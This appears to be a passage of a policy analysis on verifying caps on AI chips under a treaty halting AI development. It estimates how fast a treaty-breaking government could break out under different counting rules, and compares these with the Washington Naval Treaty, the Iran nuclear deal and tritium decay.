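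Older chips remain useful for large training runs. IFP found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

Electricity could also limit A. A million H100s draw about 700 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the work each chip does per watt rises as fast as its speed, A's upgraded stock needs no extra power. If work per watt rises by only 20 percent a year, the stock needs 44 percent more power. With only its original power supply, A would then have to switch off most of its two oldest generations of chips, and its breakout time would be 138 days.

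### Breakout with an existing model

A party that already has a model capable of AI research could break out without a new training run, by using many copies of that model to develop better methods. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before such a model exists.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines this kind of breakout under Plan A, in which the United States and China pause software progress while their stocks of chips keep growing. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI-driven research about five times as fast. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. A burst of research that takes a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

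The plan addresses this by placing each country's data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that this would work. Detection might take days, and the cheating government could copy its new models to other sites before losing the chips. The other government would also have to choose to respond even though it would lose its own data centres and might not catch up in the race that followed.

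The estimate implies that A's larger stock gives it less of an advantage than the formula suggests. If ten times the computing power gives five times the speed, three times as much gives only about 2.1 times. Suppose a year of such research on the original million H100-equivalents would be enough. After five years under a cap on chip count, B would need about 13 months and A about six. Gan assumes an even weaker effect, in which doubling the pace of research takes four times the computing power. That would reduce A's advantage to a factor of 1.7. Both relationships are assumptions about research that AI systems have not yet done on this scale.

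Using banned algorithms would shorten the breakout further. Under Plan A, companies can study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. If they made training ten times as efficient, B's breakout would take 32 days instead of 320 with the same chips.

### Other published estimates

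Nobody appears to have published a breakout estimate for two countries that differ mainly in their ability to replace chips. Existing estimates usually measure how long one country takes to catch up with another, or how much hidden computing power a country could have.

Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues consider it unclear how much longer superintelligence would take.

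The follower in Gan's model takes twelve months to close a six-month gap because about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and didn't need the leader's ideas would catch up in 4.4 months.

His case of two equally capable countries is closer to A and B. Any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so he asks how long it needs to build a decisive lead. Suppose the lead is decisive when it equals the progress a country would have made in its first Δ months at full speed. If the cheater starts d months into the pause, it needs

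τ = (1/γ) · ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) · e^(−γd)]

months, where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. In his example research capacity doubles every year. With Δ at 12 months, the time needed falls from 12 months at the start to 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two.

Breakout time falls only because the hardware stock grows during the pause. In the same model, a country whose stock stayed fixed before and after it broke out would need about 17 months at any date, because it would lack the growth that helps the other country finish in 12. Freezing both countries' stocks would therefore stop this part of the decline, but freezing only B's would leave B facing a rival whose breakout time kept falling.

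A party may have more usable chips than it declares, so estimates of hidden stocks matter for C. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses an estimate that China, with a year's preparation, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, in a scenario that begins in 2029 with a much larger world stock. A hidden stock of that size could do 10^28 FLOP in 193 days on its own. It would more than double B's million chips in the example, so it would matter far more than wear.

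A government could also speed up a breakout by pooling chips and money that companies now use separately. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that an American national project could accelerate the growth of computing power by two years. Their estimate is for an open national effort, but a government breaking a treaty would face sanctions and perhaps attacks on its data centres.

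### No chips and no factories

Destroying every chip but leaving the factories would only delay a breakout by A. With C at zero, the formula becomes T = √(2N/p). If A could make 5 million H100-equivalents a year from the first day, it would break out in 206 days, sooner than B could with its aging stock. A five-month production delay would raise this to 358 days. B, without chips or factories, could not break out until it had built a chip industry or found a supplier.

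For A as well, the long delays come from removing the factories and the machines they depend on. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding without chips or a supply chain would take a decade or more. They don't derive this figure, but it is plausible given how few companies make the essential equipment. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, points out that ASML makes only about 60 extreme ultraviolet lithography machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. ASML depends on one German company, Carl Zeiss, for the optics. Strict oversight or a production halt at one such company could block new supply everywhere, though existing machines would keep working until they broke or someone dismantled them.

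A rebuilding time of ten years is much longer than the gap between A and B in the example, where five years of unequal replacement changed their breakout times by months. But it protects the parties only if research slows as well. If methods improved threefold a year for ten years, the task that once took 792,000 H100-equivalent-years would take about 13. Sixteen surviving H100s, the most the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, could finish it in ten months. If methods improved only 1.2-fold a year, the same sixteen chips would need about 8,000 years.

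## Whether a cap should count chips, performance or age

In the five-year example, with no new production, A needs 108 days to break out if the cap limits the number of chips and 289 days if it limits their performance. The two cases are otherwise identical. Negotiators could also tie the limit to the best chip on the market, give older chips less weight, or cap the electricity the chips draw.

### One fleet, five totals

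Suppose an owner has 500 A100s, 400 H100s and 100 Rubins, Nvidia's 2026 chip. The table gives the manufacturer's specifications, except for Rubin's power draw, which is the lower of two figures in the trade press. Nvidia announced the other Rubin specifications in January 2026. TPP stands for total processing performance.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations (trillion per second) | 312 | 989 | 4,000 |
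| 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | 624 | 1,979 | 17,500 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,824 | 140,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 22 |
| Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 900 | 3,600 |
| Power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,800 |

The next table applies five rules to this fleet. The age rule halves a chip's weight for every two years since its design came out. The last two columns assume that the treaty caps the owner at the fleet's present total and that the owner then replaces every chip with a Rubin.

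| What the cap counts | Fleet's total | Share from A100s / H100s / Rubins | Rubins allowed | TPP after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 50% / 40% / 10% | 1,000 | 6.1 times today's |
| TPP | 22.8 million | 11% / 28% / 61% | 163 | unchanged |
| TPP relative to the best chip | 163 Rubins | 11% / 28% / 61% | 163 | unchanged until a better chip appears |
| Chips weighted by age | 262 | 24% / 38% / 38% | 262 | 1.6 times today's |
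| Power | 660 kilowatts | 30% / 42% / 27% | 366 | 2.2 times today's |

An owner who can't buy new chips gains nothing under any of these rules, so the last column also shows how much each rule favours A over B.

### Counting chips

Inspectors can check compliance with a cap on chip numbers using a list of serial numbers and regular visits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already requires each party to register the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters, and to update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, which stops an owner from reporting chips as dead and then moving them elsewhere. Under a cap on numbers, B's dead chips would therefore use up part of its allowance until inspectors certified their destruction.

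To cap the number of chips, the parties would first have to agree on what counts as one chip. Each Rubin package contains two processor dies. Nvidia first called its Rubin rack the NVL144, counting the dies, and later the NVL72, counting the packages. The American company Cerebras sells a processor that takes up most of a wafer and has about 57 times the area of an H100. A cap on the number of chips rewards such designs, because owners get the most computing power from their permitted chips by using the largest and newest ones.

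The rule would also disadvantage China. Measured by TPP, China's Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, while a Rubin has 8.8 times the computing power of an H100.

### TPP and the export thresholds

A cap on total performance removes this advantage, much as interwar naval treaties limited the combined tonnage of battleships. The draft treaty takes its measure from US export rules:

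TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second. Each step counts as two operations. An H100 can do 494.5 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. If a chip supports several number formats, the export rules use the format that gives the highest TPP.

BIS, the US export control agency, first used a threshold of this kind in October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to sell China a chip that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processor's speed for AI but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

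In October 2023, BIS dropped the test for links and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimetres. A chip now falls under the main controls if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Somewhat weaker chips fall under lighter rules, which start at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The A100 has a density of about 6 and the H100 about 19.

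Without the density test, a manufacturer could divide a powerful processor into several small chips, each below 4,800 TPP, and let the buyer connect them. Nvidia's H20 stays just under the thresholds in a different way. It has a large die on which much of the computing capacity is missing or switched off, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. A treaty that capped total TPP would not need a density test, because small chips add up to the same total as one large chip.

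To apply such a cap, inspectors need to know the model of every chip and have reliable specifications for it. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* covers more than 180 AI chips, but it takes the key figures from manufacturers' datasheets, and some are missing. Inspectors would have to test a secret or custom-made chip themselves. An owner could also declare chips that are slowed by software, then remove the restriction after breaking out. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit.

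### Why performance does not fit into one number

The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent by both 16-bit speed and TPP. The two measures agree for an H100, but a Rubin equals 4.0 H100s by 16-bit speed and 8.8 by TPP, because Nvidia has sped up 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic much more than 16-bit arithmetic. If the cap used 16-bit speed, the owner could replace the fleet with 238 Rubins instead of 163. A party planning to train in 8-bit arithmetic would have good reason to argue for the 16-bit unit.

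Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, matters most when a model is writing an answer, because the chip has to read the parameters again for each token (a word or part of a word). If the parameters take up 40 gigabytes, an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, can produce at most 84 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it multiplies.

The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and could produce 100 tokens in that time. It is faster than the H100 at this task despite having 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as it usually is in training. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis of US chip policy, explains that Nvidia designed the H20 this way to comply with the export rules.

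American officials have since paid more attention to memory. In April 2025, they required a licence for the H20 and for chips with similar memory or link bandwidth, and in July they agreed to grant licences. The January 2026 rule that made H200 sales possible covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

Scher and colleagues would require a party to declare any cluster that exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Seventeen A100s exceed the memory threshold, but it takes 51 to exceed the speed threshold. The memory threshold is meant to stop a party from spreading a forbidden training run over many small undeclared clusters. For most other purposes, Scher and colleagues think memory matters less than speed.

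Their wording covers any memory attached to the chip. A rule that counted only HBM would miss some designs. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's LPU has no HBM because it keeps data on the processor itself, yet it moves 150 terabytes a second. That is about seven times Rubin's rate.

The links between chips can matter even more. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a test in which Nvidia's B200 produced 941 tokens a second per chip in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack that linked 72 chips. An inspector's register would list the same TPP per chip for both systems.

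Negotiators could combine speed, memory and links in a weighted formula, but the right weights depend on the job. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how the balance between arithmetic and memory varies with the model's design and use, for instance as a chatbot or as an agent that operates a computer. A formula that suited one use would overstate or understate the value of the same chips for another.

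### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI has tried to measure this difference for inference, the running of trained models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as speed. The index estimates how much agentic work a chip can support, where a model carries out a task over many steps and repeatedly rereads a growing record of what it has done. Scores are multiples of the performance of Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 that comes in racks of 72.

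*Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100. Its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Part of the difference comes from linking more chips together. On the paper's index, a chip of the same generation has about 1.9 times as much capacity in a rack of 72 as in a server of eight.

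Memory can also have a disproportionate effect. The parameters of the top open models fill about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so loading a one-terabyte model leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for users' data. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, which would leave about 274 gigabytes per chip, nearly 16 times as much, although each chip has only 3.6 times the memory.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with data on chip sales. Rated computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. A cap on rated performance would therefore fail to count a large part of the improvement in new chips. The gap between inference capacity and rated capacity would widen more slowly in a capped fleet than in today's market, because the fleet's owner would add fewer new chips each year.

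The gap matters most for a breakout that uses copies of an existing model to do AI research. Suppose A's cap is a million H100-equivalents in 8-bit operations, and A replaces a million H100s with 400,000 GB300s. A's rated performance stays the same, but its capacity for agentic work rises tenfold. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes such research five times as fast. At that rate, A could do in ten weeks what would take B a year. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because the researchers would also need to train models, and the new chips improve less on the old ones at training.

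Using the index as the treaty's unit would create other problems. It is an estimate for one kind of work, and actual results depend heavily on software. Wing VC reports that AMD's MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second on the same model between February and May 2026, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program. *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), by the software company doubleAI, reports that the company's optimised code made B200s faster than any comparable published GB300 system. If the treaty used measured performance, a party could exceed its cap just by improving its software. It could also run slow software during the test and switch to a faster version afterwards.

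The parties would also have to specify how many users a system serves during the test. Nexithon Technologies cites results for a Rubin rack that produced about 48,900 tokens a second when handling 1,536 requests at once, or 32 per user, and 804 tokens a second when handling five, or 161 per user. Rated speed is a cruder measure, but it stays the same for a given chip from year to year.

### Fixed and sliding limits

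A cap written in TPP can become badly out of date a few years after the parties sign. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have had this problem. It exempted 18 allies from its limits on AI chip imports and kept the existing restrictions on China and other arms-embargoed countries. Most other countries would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s. Governments that signed an agreement with the United States could have doubled their caps, and approved companies could have built larger data centres under separate limits. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule.

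Because the caps were set in TPP, a country could not have gained rated performance by choosing newer chips. The same allowance would have covered 49,900 H100s or 5,600 Rubins. But the country's share of the world's computing power would have shrunk quickly. The whole allowance equals 0.25 percent of the H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If the world's stock kept tripling each year, the allowance would equal about 0.03 percent of it by the end of 2027.

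Over the same period, the caps would have become weaker limits on what a country could do. Fast 4-bit arithmetic gives the GB300 a TPP of 60,000, so a cap of 790 million TPP would allow about 13,200 of them. By the Inference Performance Index, these would have 6.6 times the agentic inference capacity of the 49,900 H100s. A country could have fallen further behind the United States and still gained far more capability than the cap was meant to allow.

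The rule also did not count orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company each year towards a country's cap. In a single year, thirty companies could together have imported as much computing power outside the cap as the cap itself allowed.

Rhodium Group distinguishes two ways of setting export thresholds over time. The Biden administration's "freeze-in-place" controls fixed the threshold so that China would fall further behind as American chips improved. Under the alternative, a sliding scale, American companies may sell better chips as Chinese ones improve. When the Trump administration agreed to H20 sales in July 2025, it argued that a fixed threshold would give Huawei the Chinese market as soon as Huawei's own chips exceeded the threshold.

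Rhodium Group objected that a sliding scale rewards China for supporting its own chipmakers. Every Huawei advance would give China a better domestic chip and push the United States to allow better imports. Chinese developers would buy the imports but keep investing in Huawei, because Washington could tighten the rules again. Rhodium Group expected the controls on chipmaking equipment to stay in place, since Nvidia would be competing with the factories that use that equipment.

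Later events fit this argument. The January 2026 rule set a TPP limit nearly nine times the H20's rating, and Beijing still held back imports, though perhaps partly as a bargaining tactic.

A treaty could set a sliding limit that rises with the performance of the best chip in the world. Negotiators might prefer this because it keeps the cap from becoming absurdly low compared with ordinary civilian hardware. It would be the worst of the five rules for B, because B's allowance would grow as much as A's but B would have no chips to fill it. If chips became 35 percent faster each year, a cap that started at one million H100-equivalents would reach 4.5 million after five years. A could fill it and break out in 65 days, compared with 108 days under a cap on chip numbers, when some of A's chips would still be older ones.

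If the limit instead followed the best chip that the weaker party could make, Rhodium Group's objection would apply directly. B would have a reason to build a chip industry, because each advance would raise its limit. Either version would require inspectors to agree every year on which chip sets the standard. A party could raise the limit by announcing a very fast chip and making only a few hundred, unless the treaty based the limit on the average of chips that factories ship in large numbers.

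### Counting electrical power

Power is the easiest quantity to measure from outside the chips. Inspectors can put a meter on a data centre's supply without knowing which chips it contains, and satellite images of cooling equipment give a rough check. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, uses the number of agents a system can serve per megawatt as the main result of its agent benchmark, because power increasingly limits how much AI a company can run.

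As chips become more efficient, though, the same power supply supports more computing. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If computing power per watt kept rising at the implied rate of about a third a year, a power cap would allow rated computing power to grow about fourfold in five years.

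The gains for agentic work may be much larger. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's results as 61,400 agents per megawatt for GB300 racks and 2,600 for the H200, a 24-fold difference. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that a Rubin rack does up to 30 times as much agentic work per megawatt as a GB300 rack. Nvidia produced both figures to sell its newer systems, so they probably show favourable cases. Even a fraction of these gains would greatly weaken a power cap on any party that can buy new chips.

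From the first day, a power cap would also favour the party with the more efficient chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Huawei's site in Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for computing alone.

An owner could get around a limit on power consumption by storing chips unplugged, or by running them slowly and speeding them up after breaking out. Limiting the size of the site's grid connection would be more reliable, because exceeding it would require bringing in generators or building new lines, which takes time and is hard to hide.

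### The case for age and the case for performance

An age rule needs less technical agreement than a performance rule. Inspectors read the model number and look up the year the design came out. They don't have to decide how much weight to give memory, links or 4-bit arithmetic, all of which tend to improve together from one generation to the next. Owners can also replace obsolete chips without asking for a higher cap, because those chips count less toward the cap each year.

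A cap that counts older chips for less must still set how fast a chip's weight falls, and that choice depends on a measure of performance. From the A100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed doubled about every 20 months and total processing performance (TPP) about every 15. Epoch AI's index of agentic inference capacity doubled about every eight months between the H100 in 2022 and the GB300 in 2025. A rule that halves a chip's weight every two years is therefore too slow by all three measures, so the fleet's owner gains from upgrading.

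A discount for age also lets a party accumulate more chips than the cap counts. Suppose A buys 1,000 chips of the newest design every year and keeps them all. If weights halve every two years, A's count can never exceed 3,414, because at that level the old chips would lose as much weight each year as the new ones add. After ten years, A would have 10,000 chips but a count of about 3,300, and it could use all 10,000 in a breakout.

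A recent design date also doesn't mean that a chip is fast. An Ascend 950 and a Rubin both date from 2026 and would count equally, although the Rubin has 17.5 times the TPP. China could reduce this disadvantage by making more copies of older designs, but only if the rule used the year of design. If it used the year of manufacture, a newly made H100 would count as much as a newly made Rubin.

A ceiling on chip capability works better than a discount. Suppose the treaty allows each party a million chips, none more capable than an H100. A party's stock can then never exceed a million H100-equivalents, and inspectors only have to count chips and check their models. The ceiling has to cover memory and links as well as speed. Otherwise a party could switch to the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The ceiling should also be based on performance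 rather than date, because a ban on post-2022 designs would exclude the Ascend 950 even though it is slower than an H100.

Counting performance is more directly justified, because in the breakout formula the time a training run takes depends on a party's total computing power, regardless of how many chips it has or how old they are. A cap on TPP keeps A's total constant and lets a party with weaker chips have more of them. It also needs little information beyond what a register of chip models already contains.

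The main objection to counting TPP is that it misses gains in inference. How serious this is depends on the kind of breakout the parties fear. If they mainly want to prevent a very large training run, rated speed in an agreed format is a reasonable measure. If they fear that a government will run many copies of a model it already has, the omission is serious, because A could comply with the cap and still gain a tenfold advantage in inference. Lowering the TPP cap each year could offset better algorithms, but it would bind A and B equally, so A would keep that advantage.

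A performance cap combined with a ceiling on each chip's speed, memory and links would close most of that gap, because A could no longer replace its H100s with GB300s. But A would have to keep factories making old designs and give up the newer chips' electricity savings in every permitted use.

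## How naval and nuclear agreements dealt with aging equipment

Governments have capped aging equipment before. Battleships and uranium centrifuges wear out and fall behind newer models, and nuclear warheads contain materials that decay, so negotiators had to decide which replacements to allow each party. None of this equipment improved as fast as chips do, and better software could not multiply the capabilities of an old battleship or warhead.

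### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), allowed the United States and Britain to each replace their old fleets with up to 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan with 315,000, and France and Italy with 175,000 each. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre above 16 inches. At the maximum size, the totals allowed fifteen ships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

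A navy could replace a ship 20 years after completing it, and could start building the successor after 17. Almost all such building also had to wait until November 1931, ten years after the negotiations opened, so the existing fleets would age together during this "building holiday". After completing a replacement, a navy had six months to disable the old ship and 18 months to scrap it. If an accident destroyed a ship, the navy could replace it immediately.

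Some fleets were more modern than others. The treaty's replacement tables separate ships that predate the Battle of Jutland in 1916 from later ones, whose designers could learn from the battle.

| | Total allowed (tons) | Pre-Jutland ships, 1925 | Post-Jutland ships, 1925 | Ships planned for 1942, all post-Jutland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 17 | 3 | 15 |
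| Japan | 315,000 | 8 | 2 | 9 |

The treaty let Britain build two of its three newer ships during the holiday, in return for scrapping four older ones. Without those two, Britain would have had one post-Jutland ship to America's three. In effect, the negotiators let Britain, which had the older fleet, replace some of its ships early.

The naval treaties also restricted refits, because a navy could otherwise rebuild an old ship into something close to a new one. Owners could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines. With a few exceptions, they could not change the side armour or the number, size or general mounting of the main guns. These detailed rules did not mention engines, which navies often replaced. Japan's *Haruna*, completed in 1915 with a top speed of about 27 knots, could reach 30 after a rebuild in the 1930s. Britain and the United States also argued over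 whether a navy could alter its guns to point higher and so shoot farther.

The larger gap was that the treaty limited total tonnage only for capital ships and aircraft carriers. The American delegation had first proposed limits on every class, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018). Under the final treaty, a navy could build any number of other warships if none exceeded 10,000 tons or had guns wider than eight inches. All five navies went on to build cruisers at or close to those limits.

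In 1930 the London Naval Treaty added limits on the total tonnage of smaller American, British and Japanese warships. Its first article, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the building holiday to the end of 1936. Under the 1922 schedule, the United States and Britain would each have started ten capital ships from 1931 to 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

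A 20-year replacement age would make little sense for chips. If chip speed rose by 35 percent a year, as in the earlier example, a replacement made 20 years later would be about 400 times as fast as the original. The ceiling on each ship is the more useful precedent, because it stopped navies from replacing old ships with much stronger ones. The cruisers show the risk of leaving anything out of a chip cap, and Nvidia has already designed chips to fit just under export thresholds. Refits are harder to control for chips than for ships, because new software can multiply what a chip achieves without any change to the hardware, while *Haruna* had to spend a long time in a shipyard to gain a few knots.

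### Centrifuges in the Iran nuclear deal

A centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the lighter atoms that reactors and bombs need. Engineers measure its output in separative work units (SWU). The 2015 deal between Iran, six other countries and the European Union limited this output by restricting the number and type of machines. The main text, in The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal*, limits capacity at Iran's Natanz plant to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. The IR-1 was Iran's oldest and weakest model, and the text uses it to express capacity much as analysts use the H100 to express computing power.

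An IR-1 provides a little under one SWU a year, so 5,060 of them provide between 4,000 and 5,000 a year. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU if a country starts with natural uranium, and somewhat less if it starts with the 300 kilograms of low-enriched material that Iran could keep. Iran would therefore have needed about a year. The Obama administration also estimated a year, up from two to three months before the deal. The calculation is the same as T = N/C for chips, with SWU in place of H100-equivalent-years. It doesn't include the time Iran would have needed to build the bomb itself.

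The European External Action Service's *Annex I* required Iran to store its surplus centrifuges at Natanz, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them continuously. Iran could replace a failed IR-1 centrifuge with one IR-1 from storage, but only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. It could not build new IR-1s until the reserve fell to 500. After that, it could build them no faster than the average rate at which they failed, and the reserve could not exceed 500.

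Iran could also have used this reserve to break out. It had installed about 18,000 IR-1s before the deal, so nearly 12,000 went into storage, more than two for each machine still enriching uranium. With all of them running again, the breakout time would have fallen back to a few months. The deal made restarting them slower by requiring Iran to remove the surplus pipework and the electronics that control the centrifuges' speed.

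Newer models threatened the one-year estimate more than spares did. If Iran had swapped its 5,060 machines for ones five times as productive, the estimate would have fallen to about ten weeks. So for most of the ten years, Iran could test its advanced IR-6 and IR-8 models only in small numbers and without accumulating enriched uranium. Iran also needed the other parties' approval to build a prototype of any new type. For 20 years, the IAEA would keep an inventory of rotor tubes and bellows, the hardest parts to make. The parties also had to agree on a way to measure the performance of existing models, so that a much-improved IR-1 would count as a breach of the cap.

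These limits were temporary. After eight years, Iran could start making up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year without rotors, and after ten years it could make complete machines and begin retiring its IR-1s. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, the pace would then depend on a non-binding long-term plan that Iran had written itself. Iran's Supreme Leader had called for a capacity of 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years. At that capacity, Iran could do 5,000 SWU of enrichment in about ten days. The United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, so the later stages were never properly tested.

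Like-for-like replacement is the part of the Iran deal that best applies to chips, because it lets a party repair its stock without upgrading it. Counting processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory would be the equivalent of counting rotors. But Iran could make its own IR-1 centrifuges, while B would need all its spares at the start. To keep a million chips running for ten years, B would need about 200,000 spares if 2 percent failed each year, and about 900,000 if 9 percent did. The larger reserve would let B nearly double its computing power in a breakout, if it had enough servers and electricity.

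The other difference is that physics fixes the separative work a bomb requires, while the computation needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve. A frozen stock of chips therefore gives less warning each year, unlike a frozen set of centrifuges.

### Letting tritium decay

A halt on production can also turn decay into a means of disarmament. In a 1988 article in *Science*, J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and his colleagues proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union pursue disarmament this way by ending production of tritium. Nearly all American warheads contained this radioactive form of hydrogen.

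Tritium makes a small fission bomb much more powerful (Cochran, Paine and Norris, *Awash in Tritium*, 1991). When the plutonium or uranium at the warhead's core begins to split, the heat causes tritium to fuse with deuterium, another form of hydrogen. This releases neutrons that split more of the core before it blows apart. The average warhead of this type needed only about 4 grams of tritium, but below a certain amount the explosive yield drops steeply. A 2020 essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute puts the yield of Britain's Trident warhead at about 100 kilotons with tritium and 0.3 kilotons without it.

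Tritium decays by 5.5 percent a year, according to a 1997 report, *The Department of Energy's Tritium Production Program*, so half of it is gone after 12.3 years. If each warhead needs a fixed amount and nobody makes more, the number of warheads that a country can keep in working order after t years is

W(t) = W₀ × 2^(−t/12.3),

where W₀ is the number it could supply at the start. The United States had about 23,400 warheads in 1987. If its tritium had been just enough for them, it could have supplied 13,300 after ten years and 5,700 after 25. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so a halt on plutonium production alone would have left the existing arsenals in place.

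The proposal came soon after the United States stopped producing tritium in 1988, when it shut down its last tritium reactor, at Savannah River in South Carolina, for safety reasons. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Tritium Factor* describes a workshop on what to do next. Some participants feared that a shortage would weaken the American deterrent, while others saw a chance to negotiate arms cuts that matched the pace of tritium's decay. Supporters also said a halt could save billions of dollars on new plants, The Washington Post reported in 1989.

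A halt in tritium production would have taken years to have any effect, because the United States had several ways to stretch its supply. The Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs* reported in 1988 that the government was still extracting tritium from material it had irradiated before the shutdown. A few months later, the newspaper's *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable* reported that an Energy Department official had told the Senate that the need for a restart was "becoming critical", but that existing supplies would last at least until the end of 1989.

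Retired warheads were the biggest source of tritium for refilling the warheads that remained. Cochran and colleagues calculated that the United States could support 12,000 warheads without new tritium until about 2000. If it cut its arsenal to 6,200 by 2010, the supply would last until 2009, and if it cut to 4,000, the supply would last until 2014. Keeping a five-year reserve would move the 2014 date up to 2010. In general, each halving of the arsenal postpones the shortage by 12.3 years.

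*Nuclear Materials* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes plans to cut the arsenal by about 75 percent from its 1988 level. Tritium decay alone would have taken nearly 25 years to force such a cut. The end of the Cold War reduced the arsenal faster than halting tritium production could have, and the United States later resumed producing tritium in commercial power reactors.

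Those reactors also show how a country might evade a halt. To prevent this, *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation* (Kalinowski and Colschen, 1995) proposed international controls on every civilian site that makes or handles tritium. The controls would cover any route by which a country could divert more than one gram within a year. According to SIPRI's essay, hiding a stock is pointless because the tritium keeps decaying, but half of it would remain after 12 years. A halt would also not affect weapons that contain no tritium, which India and Pakistan may have.

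Tritium decays at a rate between the low and high estimates of how fast chips fail, so a halt on chip production would shrink the world's stock of chips at a broadly similar pace. Owners could likewise delay the effect by stripping retired servers for parts. But chip failures, unlike tritium decay, depend on cooling, workload and repairs, so a party could not calculate its rival's future computing power as reliably.

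Better methods would also make up for the lost chips: if 5.5 percent of chips failed each year, methods would have to improve by only 5.8 percent a year to compensate. A warhead without tritium is nearly useless, but a party that has lost half its chips can still complete the same training run in twice the time. Without tight limits on research, a production halt would therefore slow the growth of AI capabilities but would not reduce them.

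### Russian and American warheads

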